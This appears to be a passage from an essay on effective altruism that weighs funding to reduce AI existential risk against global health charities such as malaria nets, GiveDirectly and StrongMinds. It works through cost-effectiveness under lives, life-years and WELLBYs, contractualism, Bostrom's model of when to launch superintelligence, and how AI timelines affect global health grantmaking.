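These percentages look too high. At the baseline, Jones calculates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's income. Yet spending 15.8% a year for ten years totals 158% of a year's income and eliminates only two thirds of that risk. Jones seems to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost.

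The slip affects the main result. In the model, it is worth spending something if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

At the baseline, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Counting all ten years of lost consumption would divide that by ten, to 0.3, and the best level of spending would then be zero. The finding that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most scenarios is therefore much weaker than it appears.

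The case for spending some money doesn't depend on that finding. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves an expected 34,000 of the 340 million people in the United States, at about $29,000 each. Even at 0.001 points, the cost is about $290,000 each, far below $10 million. On those figures, the first few billion dollars easily pass a US cost-benefit test. Whether hundreds of billions a year would pass depends on how quickly returns fall, and nobody has good evidence on that.

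Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agreed with Jones that society should invest significantly more but questioned his $10 million figure. Jones assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, as does anyone who counts present lives. Chevalier looked for evidence of what governments will pay to prevent extinction and found some in US spending on asteroid defence.

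By Chevalier's generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids. This lowered the chance of a strike that wipes out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years, saving about 4,000 expected lives. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. The calculation is rough, since part of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city rather than the country. Leaving those out raises the value to about $1.2 million.

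Low spending doesn't show that countries should spend little. Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the expense to others, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. AI safety research also protects everyone, so each government has a reason to spend less than the world needs, unlike a donor who counts all 8.2 billion lives equally.

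In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Danial Lashkari asks whether extinction is the same as the death of all individuals. He also lists catastrophes that would leave people alive, such as an extreme concentration of power. A measure that counts only deaths among people alive today gives these catastrophes no weight.

### Why passing that test does not settle the ranking

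A programme passes a US cost-benefit test if it saves lives for less than $10 million each. Global health saves a life for $5,000, which is 2,000 times less. An AI safety programme that saved lives at $1 million each would pass the test easily, but would save 200 times fewer people per dollar than malaria nets.

In Jones's baseline, spending a year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. Counting the whole world, that would save about 20 million expected lives, at $1.5 million each. On those figures, global health is 300 times more cost-effective, which reverses the ranking. Jones assumes that a dollar achieves roughly a thousandth of what the middle of the working range implies, partly because the model concerns enormous sums.

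Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, wrongly presented the paper as evidence that AI safety should receive over a thousand times more money (three orders of magnitude, or OOMs). A commenter pointed out that the same money would save far more lives through GiveWell's charities. In 2022, Lifland made a similar objection to an earlier cost-benefit case for reducing existential risk, arguing that donors should compare such work with the best opportunities anywhere in the world.

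A threshold of $10 million per life is sensible for a finance ministry deciding how to protect its own citizens, because its alternatives to AI safety are usually road safety or lower taxes. But a donor can't use it to decide whether to prefer AI work to bed nets.

### If small benefits to many people do not add up

So far we have added up tiny benefits to 8.2 billion people and counted the total as large. Some moral theories reject adding benefits across people in this way. According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an act is wrong if we could not justify it to each person it affects. We compare people's claims to be helped one at a time, and the weak claims of many people cannot combine to outweigh one person's strong claim.

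Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author apply this to charity in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. They start with a case from Scanlon in which the harms are certain. A technician is trapped against live wires during the World Cup final, and we can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast for millions of viewers. We should do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

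Fischer and the co-author then extend the idea to risks. Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or the risk to all the others. Helping Amy would prevent half a death in expectation, and helping the others would prevent two, so a donor who maximises lives saved would help the 200. A contractualist would probably help Amy, because she stands to gain fifty times as much as anyone else.

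The remaining step in the argument is that donating to nets is like rescuing Amy, while donating to AI safety is like helping the 200. GiveWell's figures for Nigeria imply that a net lowers a child's risk of dying by about 0.45 percentage points (0.68% a year × 55% × 1.2 years). At the middle estimate, $1 billion of AI work lowers each person's risk by 0.01 percentage points. The child with the net therefore gains about 45 times as much, and still gains more than four times as much at the top of the working range.

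The comparison depends on how much money we consider. A larger budget for nets reaches more children but doesn't help each child more, whereas a larger budget for AI safety keeps lowering everybody's risk. With $100,000, nets clearly do more for an individual. With tens of billions over many years, AI work might cut each person's risk by more than 0.45 points, if returns don't fall too fast. Fischer and the co-author concede that AI work wins if the risk is high enough and the reduction large enough, though they doubt that most people should believe this.

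AI work may not even need to match a net's benefit to each person. The two authors allow that many people's claims can outweigh one person's slightly stronger claim. For instance, it might be right to help 1,000 people who each face a 49% risk of death before one person who faces 50%. If AI work cut everyone's risk by 0.4 percentage points, it could then rank higher because it helps more people. However, some children gain far more than average from a net. Where 30% of people catch malaria in a year, a child with a weakened immune system who has a 50% chance of dying if infected faces a 15% risk of death. AI work could lower someone's risk by that much only if their risk of dying from AI were at least 15% to begin with.

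Under contractualism, counting future people would not put AI work in the lead, because any particular possible person has a minuscule chance of ever existing and therefore almost no claim to our help. Emma Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, argues that contractualism is largely incompatible with giving priority to the far future.

Contractualism has an awkward implication when it compares risks instead of outcomes. Suppose one missile will certainly kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another will kill 1,000 people somewhere among the millions who live in large cities. We can shoot down only one. If we compare claims one at a time, we should save Bob and let the thousand die, because each city resident faces only a very small risk. Many people will take that as a reason to reject the theory, or at least this version of it. But Fischer's case is conditional on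 contractualism, and a donor who thinks the theory has some chance of being right still has a reason to give part of the money to nets, even if AI work would save more lives in expectation.

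## What changes when the unit is a remaining year of life?

Counting remaining life-years instead of present lives gives more weight to the young. That favours global health, because malaria mostly kills small children, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages.

In the running example, $1 billion of global health spending buys 12 million life-years, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would take 328 billion. The break-even risk reduction is therefore

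12 million / 328 billion ≈ 0.000037, or 0.0037 percentage points.

The figure was 0.0024 when the unit was a present life. It rises by only half when the unit is a remaining year of life, because a saved child gains 60 years and the average person would lose 40 in an AI catastrophe.

| Fall in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year | R | Verdict |
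|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 328,000 | $3,050 | 0.03 | The ranking is reversed |
| 0.001 | 3.28 million | $305 | 0.3 | Competitive |
| 0.01 | 32.8 million | $30 | 2.7 | Competitive |
| 0.1 | 328 million | $3 | 27 | AI risk leads |
| 1 | 3.28 billion | $0.30 | 270 | AI risk dominates |

Global health saves a life-year for about $83. Every verdict in the table is the same as for present lives. GiveWell's current weights for a five-year-old and a forty-year-old also have a ratio of about 60 to 40, so a donor who uses them would get about the same answer.

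### When the years come

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Economists call this pure time preference and express it as an annual discount rate. At 3% a year, the child's 60 years are worth about 28 years now, and the average person's 40 are worth about 23. The child's advantage shrinks from 50% to about 20%, and the break-even falls to 0.0029 percentage points. These figures assume everyone alive has 40 years left. In reality the number varies from person to person, which makes the advantage shrink a little less.

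The date of the catastrophe has a larger effect. If it comes decades from now, those of today's people who are still alive will be old, with few years left to lose. As a rough illustration, suppose that the ages of today's population run evenly from 0 to 80 and that everyone dies at 80. The average person then has 40 years left, as in the running example. A later catastrophe takes fewer years from them:

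| Catastrophe comes in | Share of today's people still alive | Years lost per person alive today | Break-even, in percentage points | R at 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 40 | 0.0037 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 88% | 31 | 0.0048 | 2.1 |
| 20 years | 75% | 23 | 0.0065 | 1.5 |
| 30 years | 63% | 16 | 0.0094 | 1.1 |
| 50 years | 38% | 6 | 0.026 | 0.4 |

A 50-year delay before AI becomes dangerous cuts the number of people alive today whose lives are at stake by a factor of less than three, but it cuts their remaining life-years by a factor of seven. Someone who counts only those years should therefore care a great deal about the timing. A discount rate would reduce the figures in the later rows further.

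A catastrophe in the near future also shortens the lives that malaria nets save. Suppose there is a 10% risk that AI kills everyone in exactly ten years. A child saved today has a 90% chance of living the full 60 years and a 10% chance of living only ten, so the expected gain is

0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 years.

The $1 billion of nets now buys 11 million life-years instead of 12 million, a loss of 8%. The child would gain 35 expected years if the risk were 50%, and 15 if it were 90%. If $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.01 points in each case, R is 2.3 at a 10% risk, 3.6 at 50% and 8.4 at 90%. Ten years of life for $5,000 is still cheap, so even someone who is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone in ten years can't dismiss nets on the ground that the children will die anyway.

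### An estimate from 2018

Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, reached a much less favourable result than the middle of the table above. Lewis was testing the common belief that preventing extinction matters only if future generations count. The estimate covers extinction from any cause:

1. The world has 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. They have 32.5 years left on average, or 247 billion life-years in total.
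2. The risk of extinction is 1% over the century, and the same in every year, which makes it 0.01% a year.
3. Spending $1 billion *every year* lowers the risk by 1% in relative terms, so that the risk over the century falls from 1% to 0.99%.
4. One year's $1 billion therefore lowers that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%, a fall of one in a million.

One millionth of 247 billion life-years is 247,000, at a cost of about $4,050 each. Lewis used ranges instead of single values, which raised the average fall in risk to 1.3 in a million and the expected saving to 330,000 life-years, or about $3,000 each. But Lewis reports a mean cost of $9,200, within a range of $1,500 to $26,000, and rounds it to about $10,000 in the conclusion.

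The figures probably differ because the model calculates the cost per life-year in each simulated case and then averages the results. Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save a million life-years or 100,000. The cost per life-year is $1,000 in one case and $10,000 in the other, an average of $5,500. But the expected number of life-years saved is 550,000, at about $1,800 each. A donor who wants to save as many expected life-years as possible should use the lower figure, so $3,000 is a better summary of Lewis's inputs than $9,200.

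Lewis concluded that, for someone who counts only existing people, reducing extinction risk is probably less cost-effective than the best global health work but is more cost-effective than much of what rich countries spend on healthcare. The correction doesn't change this. At $3,000 per life-year, extinction risk work still costs 36 times as much as global health does in the running example, which reverses the ranking.

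This seems to contradict Eli Lifland's estimate of $375 per present life for AI work, which comes to about $9.40 per life-year if each person has 40 years left. Changing Lewis's inputs one at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Change to Lewis's estimate | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| None, using single values | $4,050 |
| The starting risk is 10%, not 1% | $405 |
| A 1% relative reduction costs $3 billion, not $100 billion | $12 |
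| 8 billion people have 40 years left, instead of 7.6 billion with 32.5 | $9.40 |

The $100 billion is Lewis's $1 billion a year for a century, and the $3 billion is Lifland's $100 million a year for 30 years. The two changes in the middle rows determine how many percentage points a dollar buys, and together they account for a factor of 333, while population and remaining years account for a factor of 1.3. Changing the unit also has little effect. By Lewis's single-value estimate, reducing AI risk costs 26 times as much as global health per present life and 49 times as much per life-year, so AI risk ranks below global health in both units.

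A reader of Lewis's estimate described another model, built with Denise Melchin at the Centre for Effective Altruism, that illustrates the same point. It put 245 billion years of healthy life at stake, almost exactly Lewis's total. But it assumed that 10,000 researchers, at £50,000 each per year, could lower the risk by one percentage point in ten years. That gave a cost of £2 per year of healthy life, which the reader later thought was 10 to 100 times too low. Another reader mistook Lewis's $1 billion a year for a single payment for the whole century and got about $40 per year of healthy life.

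Readers also questioned whether a death is bad in proportion to the years it removes. On the *time-relative interest account*, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan defends, it also matters how strong the person's psychological ties to their future self are. A two-year-old's ties are weak, so saving a twenty-year-old does more good. One reader expected this view to weaken the case for reducing extinction risk, because it discounts everyone's distant future. Another replied that it would weaken the case for malaria nets at least as much. The reply seems right, because nets mainly save small children. If a small child's future years counted for half as much as other people's, R at the middle estimate would rise from 2.7 to 5.5.

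A more radical view, which goes back to Epicurus, is that death isn't bad for the person who dies, because nobody is left for it to be bad for. On that view, a painless extinction would be no great loss to existing people, and bed nets would be valuable mainly for preventing illness and grief.

Lewis also points out that "existing people" can mean different things. Some person-affecting views count whoever would be alive when the disaster happens, so on these views planting a bomb with a thousand-year timer is still wrong. Someone who holds such a view should ignore the fall in the timing table above, but would still give no weight to the generations that extinction would prevent from existing.

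### If AI could greatly lengthen lives

Everything so far assumes ordinary lifespans, but Bostrom assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could cure ageing. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any year. If everyone kept that death rate permanently, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections.

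Suppose the world can either launch superintelligence now or never launch it, and that a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. Launching raises the life expectancy of people alive today if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

Discounting at 3% a year lowers the limit from 97% to 44%. At that rate, Bostrom's formulas make the 1,400 years worth about 33 and the 40 years worth about 18. (The 18 is lower than the 23 above because people in this model die at a constant rate, some of them soon.) The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the thirty-first century as much as next year.

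Bostrom's paper is about when to launch AI and doesn't compare charities, but we can use its lifespans in the comparison. If a catastrophe would take 1,400 years from each person, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 1.15 billion life-years in expectation. Global health saves 12 million, so the ratio R is 96, and AI risk almost dominates.

That calculation gives the longer lifespan to everyone except the children saved by nets. A five-year-old whom a net keeps alive would also be there when ageing is cured. If the child gains 1,400 years too, the lifespans cancel and R is 4.1, the same as when we counted present lives. The table shows what happens if long lifespans are only a possibility:

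| Chance that survivors get 1,400 years | Expected years lost per person in a catastrophe | Expected years gained by a saved child | R at 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 60 | 2.7 |
| 1% | 54 | 73 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 176 | 194 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 720 | 730 | 4.0 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 1,400 | 4.1 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out the risk that a catastrophe later kills the saved child, which would raise R slightly. Even a 10% chance of very long lives nearly removes the difference in expected remaining years between the child and everyone else, so the comparison goes back to counting lives. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing therefore has good reason to think both causes are far more valuable than they seem, but little reason to rank them differently.

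The cancellation isn't exact, partly because of timing. If a launch is 30 years away, then on the rough assumptions above, more than a third of people alive today will have died before it, but a child saved now will very probably still be alive. R is then about 2.6.

Unequal access would have the opposite effect. Some of Bostrom's readers doubted that everyone would get the treatments, and poor children in Nigeria or Congo might be among the last. But R would reach 30 only if just one in ten of the children saved by nets got the longer lifespan while almost everyone else did. That is hard to imagine because billions of other people are also poor.

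Preventing an AI catastrophe gives people 1,400 more years of life only if superintelligence then arrives and goes well. If the world avoids the catastrophe by never building superintelligence, people keep their ordinary 40 remaining years.

### How long to wait

In practice the choice is not between now and never, because waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer. But people die while the world waits, and they lose the long lives they might have had. Bostrom works out the launch date that maximises the life expectancy of people alive today. Let p₀ be the probability that launching today kills everyone, and r the rate at which safety work lowers that probability. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. The best delay in years is

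t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by 5% of its current level each year. The best delay in the model is then about nine years, by which time the risk is 32%. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by roughly 1.6 percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during that year, about two thirds of whom would have survived a launch. The gain and the loss are about equal, so there is no net benefit to waiting longer. If the risk starts at 10% and falls at the same rate, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

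Discounting favors a later launch, because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add, while the danger of dying soon keeps almost its full weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay in the 50% example is about 15 years, and the risk at launch is 23%.

The model exaggerates how many people die during the wait. A death rate of 1/40 applied to 8.2 billion people means 205 million deaths in the first year, but the true number is about 62 million by Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. The 1/40 is chosen to match an average of 40 remaining years, but real death rates start lower and rise as a population ages. If the death rate stayed at its current 0.76%, the undiscounted delay in the example would be 28 years, with a risk of 12% at launch. Because the rate will rise, the right answer for these assumptions is between nine and 28 years. Launching eventually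 is still the best choice in the model, but realistic death rates make the best delay considerably longer.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research moves fastest just after researchers have a system they could launch, because they can then test the actual system. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. But the paper also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving development to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

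Old and sick people gain most from an early launch because they are less likely to live until a later one. Bostrom adds that poor people generally have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner. Donors to global health often want to give that extra weight, so they may find this argument more persuasive than they would like.

### When AI safety work costs life-years

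If AI would bring very long lives, slowing it down would lose some of those extra years of life. At the middle estimate, $1 billion of work to reduce AI risk saves an expected 820,000 people, which is about how many die worldwide every five days. If that spending also delayed superintelligence by more than five days, the delay would lose more life-years than the spending saved, assuming that a successful launch would have prevented nearly all the deaths during the delay.

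The margin doesn't grow much if long lives are merely possible. It is six days if the chance of them is 10%, and about 19 days if the chance is 1%. Lower odds reduce the loss from delay, but they also reduce the loss from a catastrophe, because there is less life to lose. If there is no chance of long lives, delay causes no loss of this kind, and the old result stands.

Delaying AI by a full year would deprive about 62 million people of their chance of a long life. The delay must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to make up for that loss. Many people who worry about AI would expect a well-used year to lower the risk by more than that, at least at first. But if they count only people alive today, they should still count this loss against a pause.

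Safety work that causes no delay avoids this problem. Research on detecting deception in AI systems, done while development continues, increases expected remaining life-years whenever it lowers the risk. It may even bring a launch forward if developers are waiting for evidence that their systems are safe. So a donor who counts remaining life-years and expects AI to cure ageing should distinguish between kinds of AI safety work much more sharply than one who expects ordinary lifespans. William MacAskill worries that people who learn about AI risk as a threat to themselves may end up wanting faster development, and he is right about at least some of them.

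One critic of this approach considered a rule that accepts delay only if each year of it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, and said that following the rule consistently would probably lead to extinction within a century. Someone else replied that humanity would face the choice only once, because a successful AI launch would end most of the deaths that count against waiting. They thought the rule would still justify about ten years' delay before anyone builds vastly superhuman AI, and far more spending on safety than is likely.

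### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom's paper states this openly, but Häggström thinks the statement only lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may still act on. Bostrom has replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a better view and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also conceded that people might quote his paper misleadingly.

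The restriction matters a great deal, because even a modest concern for future generations calls for much more caution. One reader proposed a test in which people give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come later. Under Bostrom's original formula, this moves the launch in the 50% example from about nine years away to about 22 and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Existing people may also want things that their own life expectancy doesn't measure, such as for humanity to continue or for their children to grow up in a world they recognise. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom considers people's concern for their families and argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later AI launch for their grandchildren's sake, while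 grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This is a fair answer about living relatives, but it leaves out the wish for humanity to continue after them.

Häggström argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing this. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the process that settles the outcome probably won't be ideal or fully legitimate, and that the practical question is how people might improve it at the margin. This doesn't really answer Häggström, who asked what would make a launch permissible.

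Another critic pointed out that the 97% limit is the same for two different gambles. In the first, a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. In the second, it is certain to kill 97% of people and give each of the rest 1,400 years. Both have the same expected number of life-years, but most people would find the second monstrous. The critic added that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about the future at all, because the survivors in the second could rebuild.

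Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for people valuing their thousandth year less than their fiftieth, which makes their conclusions more cautious. He also said that killing people by lottery might be wrong for reasons that don't apply to allowing a risky technology, even if the numbers were the same. These replies are reasonable, but the objection is to using life-years as the unit. The total can be the same whether a few people live very long lives or many people live ordinary ones, so someone who cares about that difference needs to account for it separately.

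Some readers thought the paper neglected other ways to lengthen lives, such as medical research or freezing people's bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify waiting longer for AI. But he noted that medical research on ageing has been slow, and that hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

Bostrom also discusses the view that years beyond about 70 add little value, because by then a person has already had a full life. This view would remove most of the benefit of very long lifespans and favour a much later launch. The comparison between AI risk and global health would again use roughly ordinary lifespans, so a saved child would have many more valuable years left than the average adult. Bostrom rejects the view, suggesting that people hold it because old age now usually brings illness and loneliness, which a cure for ageing would change.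 He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

### What short timelines mean for global health donors

Tristan Cook argues that if AI may transform the world within a decade or two, donors who stay with global health should spend more on programmes that help quickly. Pain relief does all its good at once, whereas education pays off over decades, and AI may make those later benefits irrelevant. In one of Cook's illustrations, the best fast programmes do five times as much good as slow ones in their first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. The slow programmes are then the better choice unless there is a serious chance that their later benefits will never arrive. Cook says the model is sensitive to its inputs and not robust enough to guide decisions.

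Cleo Nardo, by contrast, argues that donors should prefer saving a child from malaria to giving families cash if AI is likely to make lives much longer and better. The benefits of saving a child are spread over 60 years, which makes it seem like a slow programme. But Nardo's reasoning is that a child who dies would miss the best part of their life, while a few years of extra income will hardly matter to people who go on to live for centuries. In Nardo's example, which uses invented numbers, cash does 2.5 times as much good as malaria nets if superintelligence never comes. If there is a 50% chance that it comes in 50 years, nets do about twice as much good as cash.

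The two arguments fit together better than they seem to. Both imply that income gains far in the future deserve less weight. They differ over saving lives because Cook assumes that slow programmes produce nothing after AI arrives, while Nardo assumes that a surviving child will benefit enormously. One reader objected to Nardo that AI will probably kill everyone. Nardo answered that the argument would still be persuasive with an 80% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of very long lives and a 10% chance that life goes on as usual. If AI arrives in ten years and long lives last another 1,400, a child saved today gains

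0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,410 + 0.1 × 60 = 155 years

on average, more than twice the ordinary 60. But almost all of this comes from the 10% chance of a very long life, and discounting would remove most of it.

The effect on programmes that raise incomes is easier to estimate. GiveWell has discounted these future benefits by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for the chance that some upheaval prevents them. Sanjay Joshi, of the charity research group SoGive, tentatively suggests 4.8%, mainly to allow for catastrophic risks. That rate would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming children by about 15%. A further calculation, based on a forecast of a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by 2040, raises the rate to 7% and cuts the estimate by about 45%. This cut may be too large, because AI could take years to change much in the poorest countries, and the extra income would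 still be useful until then.

Few people working on global health seem to have made such changes. In the online discussion *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation said that AI forecasts make no difference to their daily work of making net distributions more efficient and transparent. Conrad (2026), who funds work on alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that grantmakers outside AI are still mostly unprepared. Conrad puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within one to six years at 50% or more, and recommends more grants that would still be worthwhile if it did.

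A reader asked why someone who believed this wouldn't move to AI work. Conrad accepted that more grantmakers should consider it, but thought most know their own field better and would be less useful in AI than people with years of experience there. For those who stay in global health, someone responding to Cook suggested looking for cheaper help that doesn't need to last, such as nets that wear out after a year, or HIV treatment that would be too expensive for a lifetime but not for the few years until AI arrives.

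## What changes when the unit is wellbeing?

A count of life-years treats a year of severe depression and a year of contentment as equal, while WELLBYs give more weight to the better year. Saving a life therefore counts for less where people are less satisfied, as they are in most countries that receive malaria nets. Programmes that improve lives without lengthening them, such as therapy for depression, also become serious alternatives to AI work.

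### Converting a life into WELLBYs

Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, describe the usual method. For someone whose life satisfaction stays the same,

WELLBYs gained = years gained × (life satisfaction − neutral point).

In Dupret and Plant's example, someone lives another 30 years at a wellbeing score of 7. Those years are worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5 and 150 if it is 2. The full version of the calculation also discounts later years and adds the benefit of sparing the person's family grief.

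One point is a large difference. In rich countries, depressed people score about 1.3 points lower than others, and doubling someone's income is associated with a rise of only 0.2 points, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026).

The scores come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people aged 15 and over to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) gives national averages for 2023 to 2025. Finland comes first at 7.8. Among countries where donors fund bed nets, Nigeria averages 4.8, Uganda 4.5, Togo 4.3 and the Democratic Republic of the Congo 3.8. The Happier Lives Institute's *6 lessons about world happiness from the World Happiness Report* puts the world average for 2024 at 5.5 if every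 country counts equally and 5.3 if every person does.

The calculations below use an average life satisfaction of 5.5 for the world and 4.5 for children saved by bednets. Using 5.3 for the world would lower the value of AI work by 4% at a neutral point of 0 and by 13% at a neutral point of 4. The 4.5 is also rough, because nobody knows how satisfied today's small children will be over the next 60 years. In *The elephant in the bednet*, Plant, McGuire and Dupret started from the same 4.5, subtracted half a point because nets go to poorer households, and added almost a full point because life satisfaction in these countries had been rising.

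### What the neutral point does

With a neutral point of 2, saving a child is worth 60 × 2.5 = 150 WELLBYs, so $1 billion of global health spending buys 30 million. A catastrophe that killed everyone would cost each person 40 × 3.5 = 140 WELLBYs on average, or 1.15 trillion in total. Dividing 30 million by 1.15 trillion gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.0026 percentage points.

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from saving one child | WELLBYs lost per person in a catastrophe | Break-even, in percentage points | R at 0.01 points |
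|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 270 | 220 | 0.0030 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 150 | 140 | 0.0026 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.0012 | 8.2 |

The causes are competitive in every row. The child gains more years than the average person would lose, but at a lower score. At a neutral point of 2.5, these differences cancel, so R is 4.1, the same as for a simple count of present lives.

R rises quickly as the neutral point gets close to the children's score. At a neutral point of 4.4, each year a child gains is worth a tenth of a WELLBY, while the average person worldwide would still lose 1.1 WELLBYs for each year of life lost, so R is 30. R also varies widely by country. At a neutral point of 4, it is 5 for nets in Nigeria and 15 in Togo, and in Congo saving a life counts as a small harm.

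Most of that rise disappears if we count what nets do besides saving lives. Plant and colleagues estimate that preventing a death spares the household about 7 WELLBYs of grief, and that children who avoid malaria earn more as adults, which adds about 4 WELLBYs per $1,000 spent. For $1 billion, these effects come to roughly 5.5 million WELLBYs. Including them lowers R from 8.2 to 4.3 at a neutral point of 4. At 4.5, where saving the children's lives has no value, R is 6. Plant and colleagues had already cut GiveWell's estimate of the income effect by about three quarters, so R would be even lower with GiveWell's figure. With these effects included, AI risk has a very large lead over nets only if the neutral point is in a narrow band just below 5.

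### Where the neutral point might be

Dupret and Plant collected eight survey estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, the estimate was 1.26 for the point at which life is no longer worth living and 5.30 for the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied. The lowest estimate comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said at what point life becomes "worse than dying". It is the only estimate from sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths occur.

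Theory doesn't settle where the neutral point should be either. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can score below 0. A neutral point of 5 has a clear rationale, since someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied seems to have zero wellbeing, but it implies that extending the average life in Nigeria or Uganda does harm. Dupret and Plant point out that numbers in between avoid both problems but have no justification.

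High neutral points have an even stranger implication for extinction. The pilot's neutral point of 5.30 equals the world's average score, so on that figure the painless death of everyone alive would be no loss to them overall. With a neutral point of 6.05, their deaths would benefit them overall. The questions behind these figures probably measured something other than the point at which people would rather be dead.

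If wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, perhaps people should also decide for themselves when life is worth continuing. The neutral point could then vary between countries. Suppose it is 0.56 for the children saved by nets, as in Ghana and Kenya, and 2.5 for the world, close to the result of a survey of 1,800 people in Brazil, China and the UK. Saving a child is then worth 236 WELLBYs, the average person would lose 120 in a catastrophe, and R falls to about 2.

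### Therapy and cash

The neutral point doesn't affect the value of therapy or cash, because it cancels out when we subtract the score before from the score after. StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression with group therapy, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, spends about $45 per person. The Happier Lives Institute's *How we vet charities* puts the effect at 1.8 WELLBYs per person, or one WELLBY for $24.77. GiveDirectly, which gives poor people $1,000 each, produces a WELLBY for about $132. Friendship Bench, another therapy charity, looks cheaper at $20.61 per WELLBY, but the Happier Lives Institute paused its recommendation of the charity in 2026 to reassess it.

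A higher neutral point leaves these prices unchanged and makes preventing extinction less valuable:

| Neutral point | Cost per WELLBY of AI work at 0.01 points | Break-even against therapy, in percentage points | R against therapy | R against cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5.50 | 0.0022 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 2 | $8.70 | 0.0035 | 2.8 | 15 |
| 4 | $20 | 0.0082 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| 5 | $61 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

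Raising the neutral point makes AI work look better compared with nets but worse compared with therapy. Therapy overtakes AI work at a neutral point of about 4.3. If $1 billion buys only 0.001 points, the bottom of the working range, therapy is already ahead by three or four times at a neutral point of 2.

But nobody could spend $1 billion on therapy at this price. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that StrongMinds can use about $4 million more before its cost-effectiveness changes. Cash transfers are much easier to expand, so they are the more realistic alternative for a donor with $1 billion, and AI work ranks above them at neutral points of 0 and 2.

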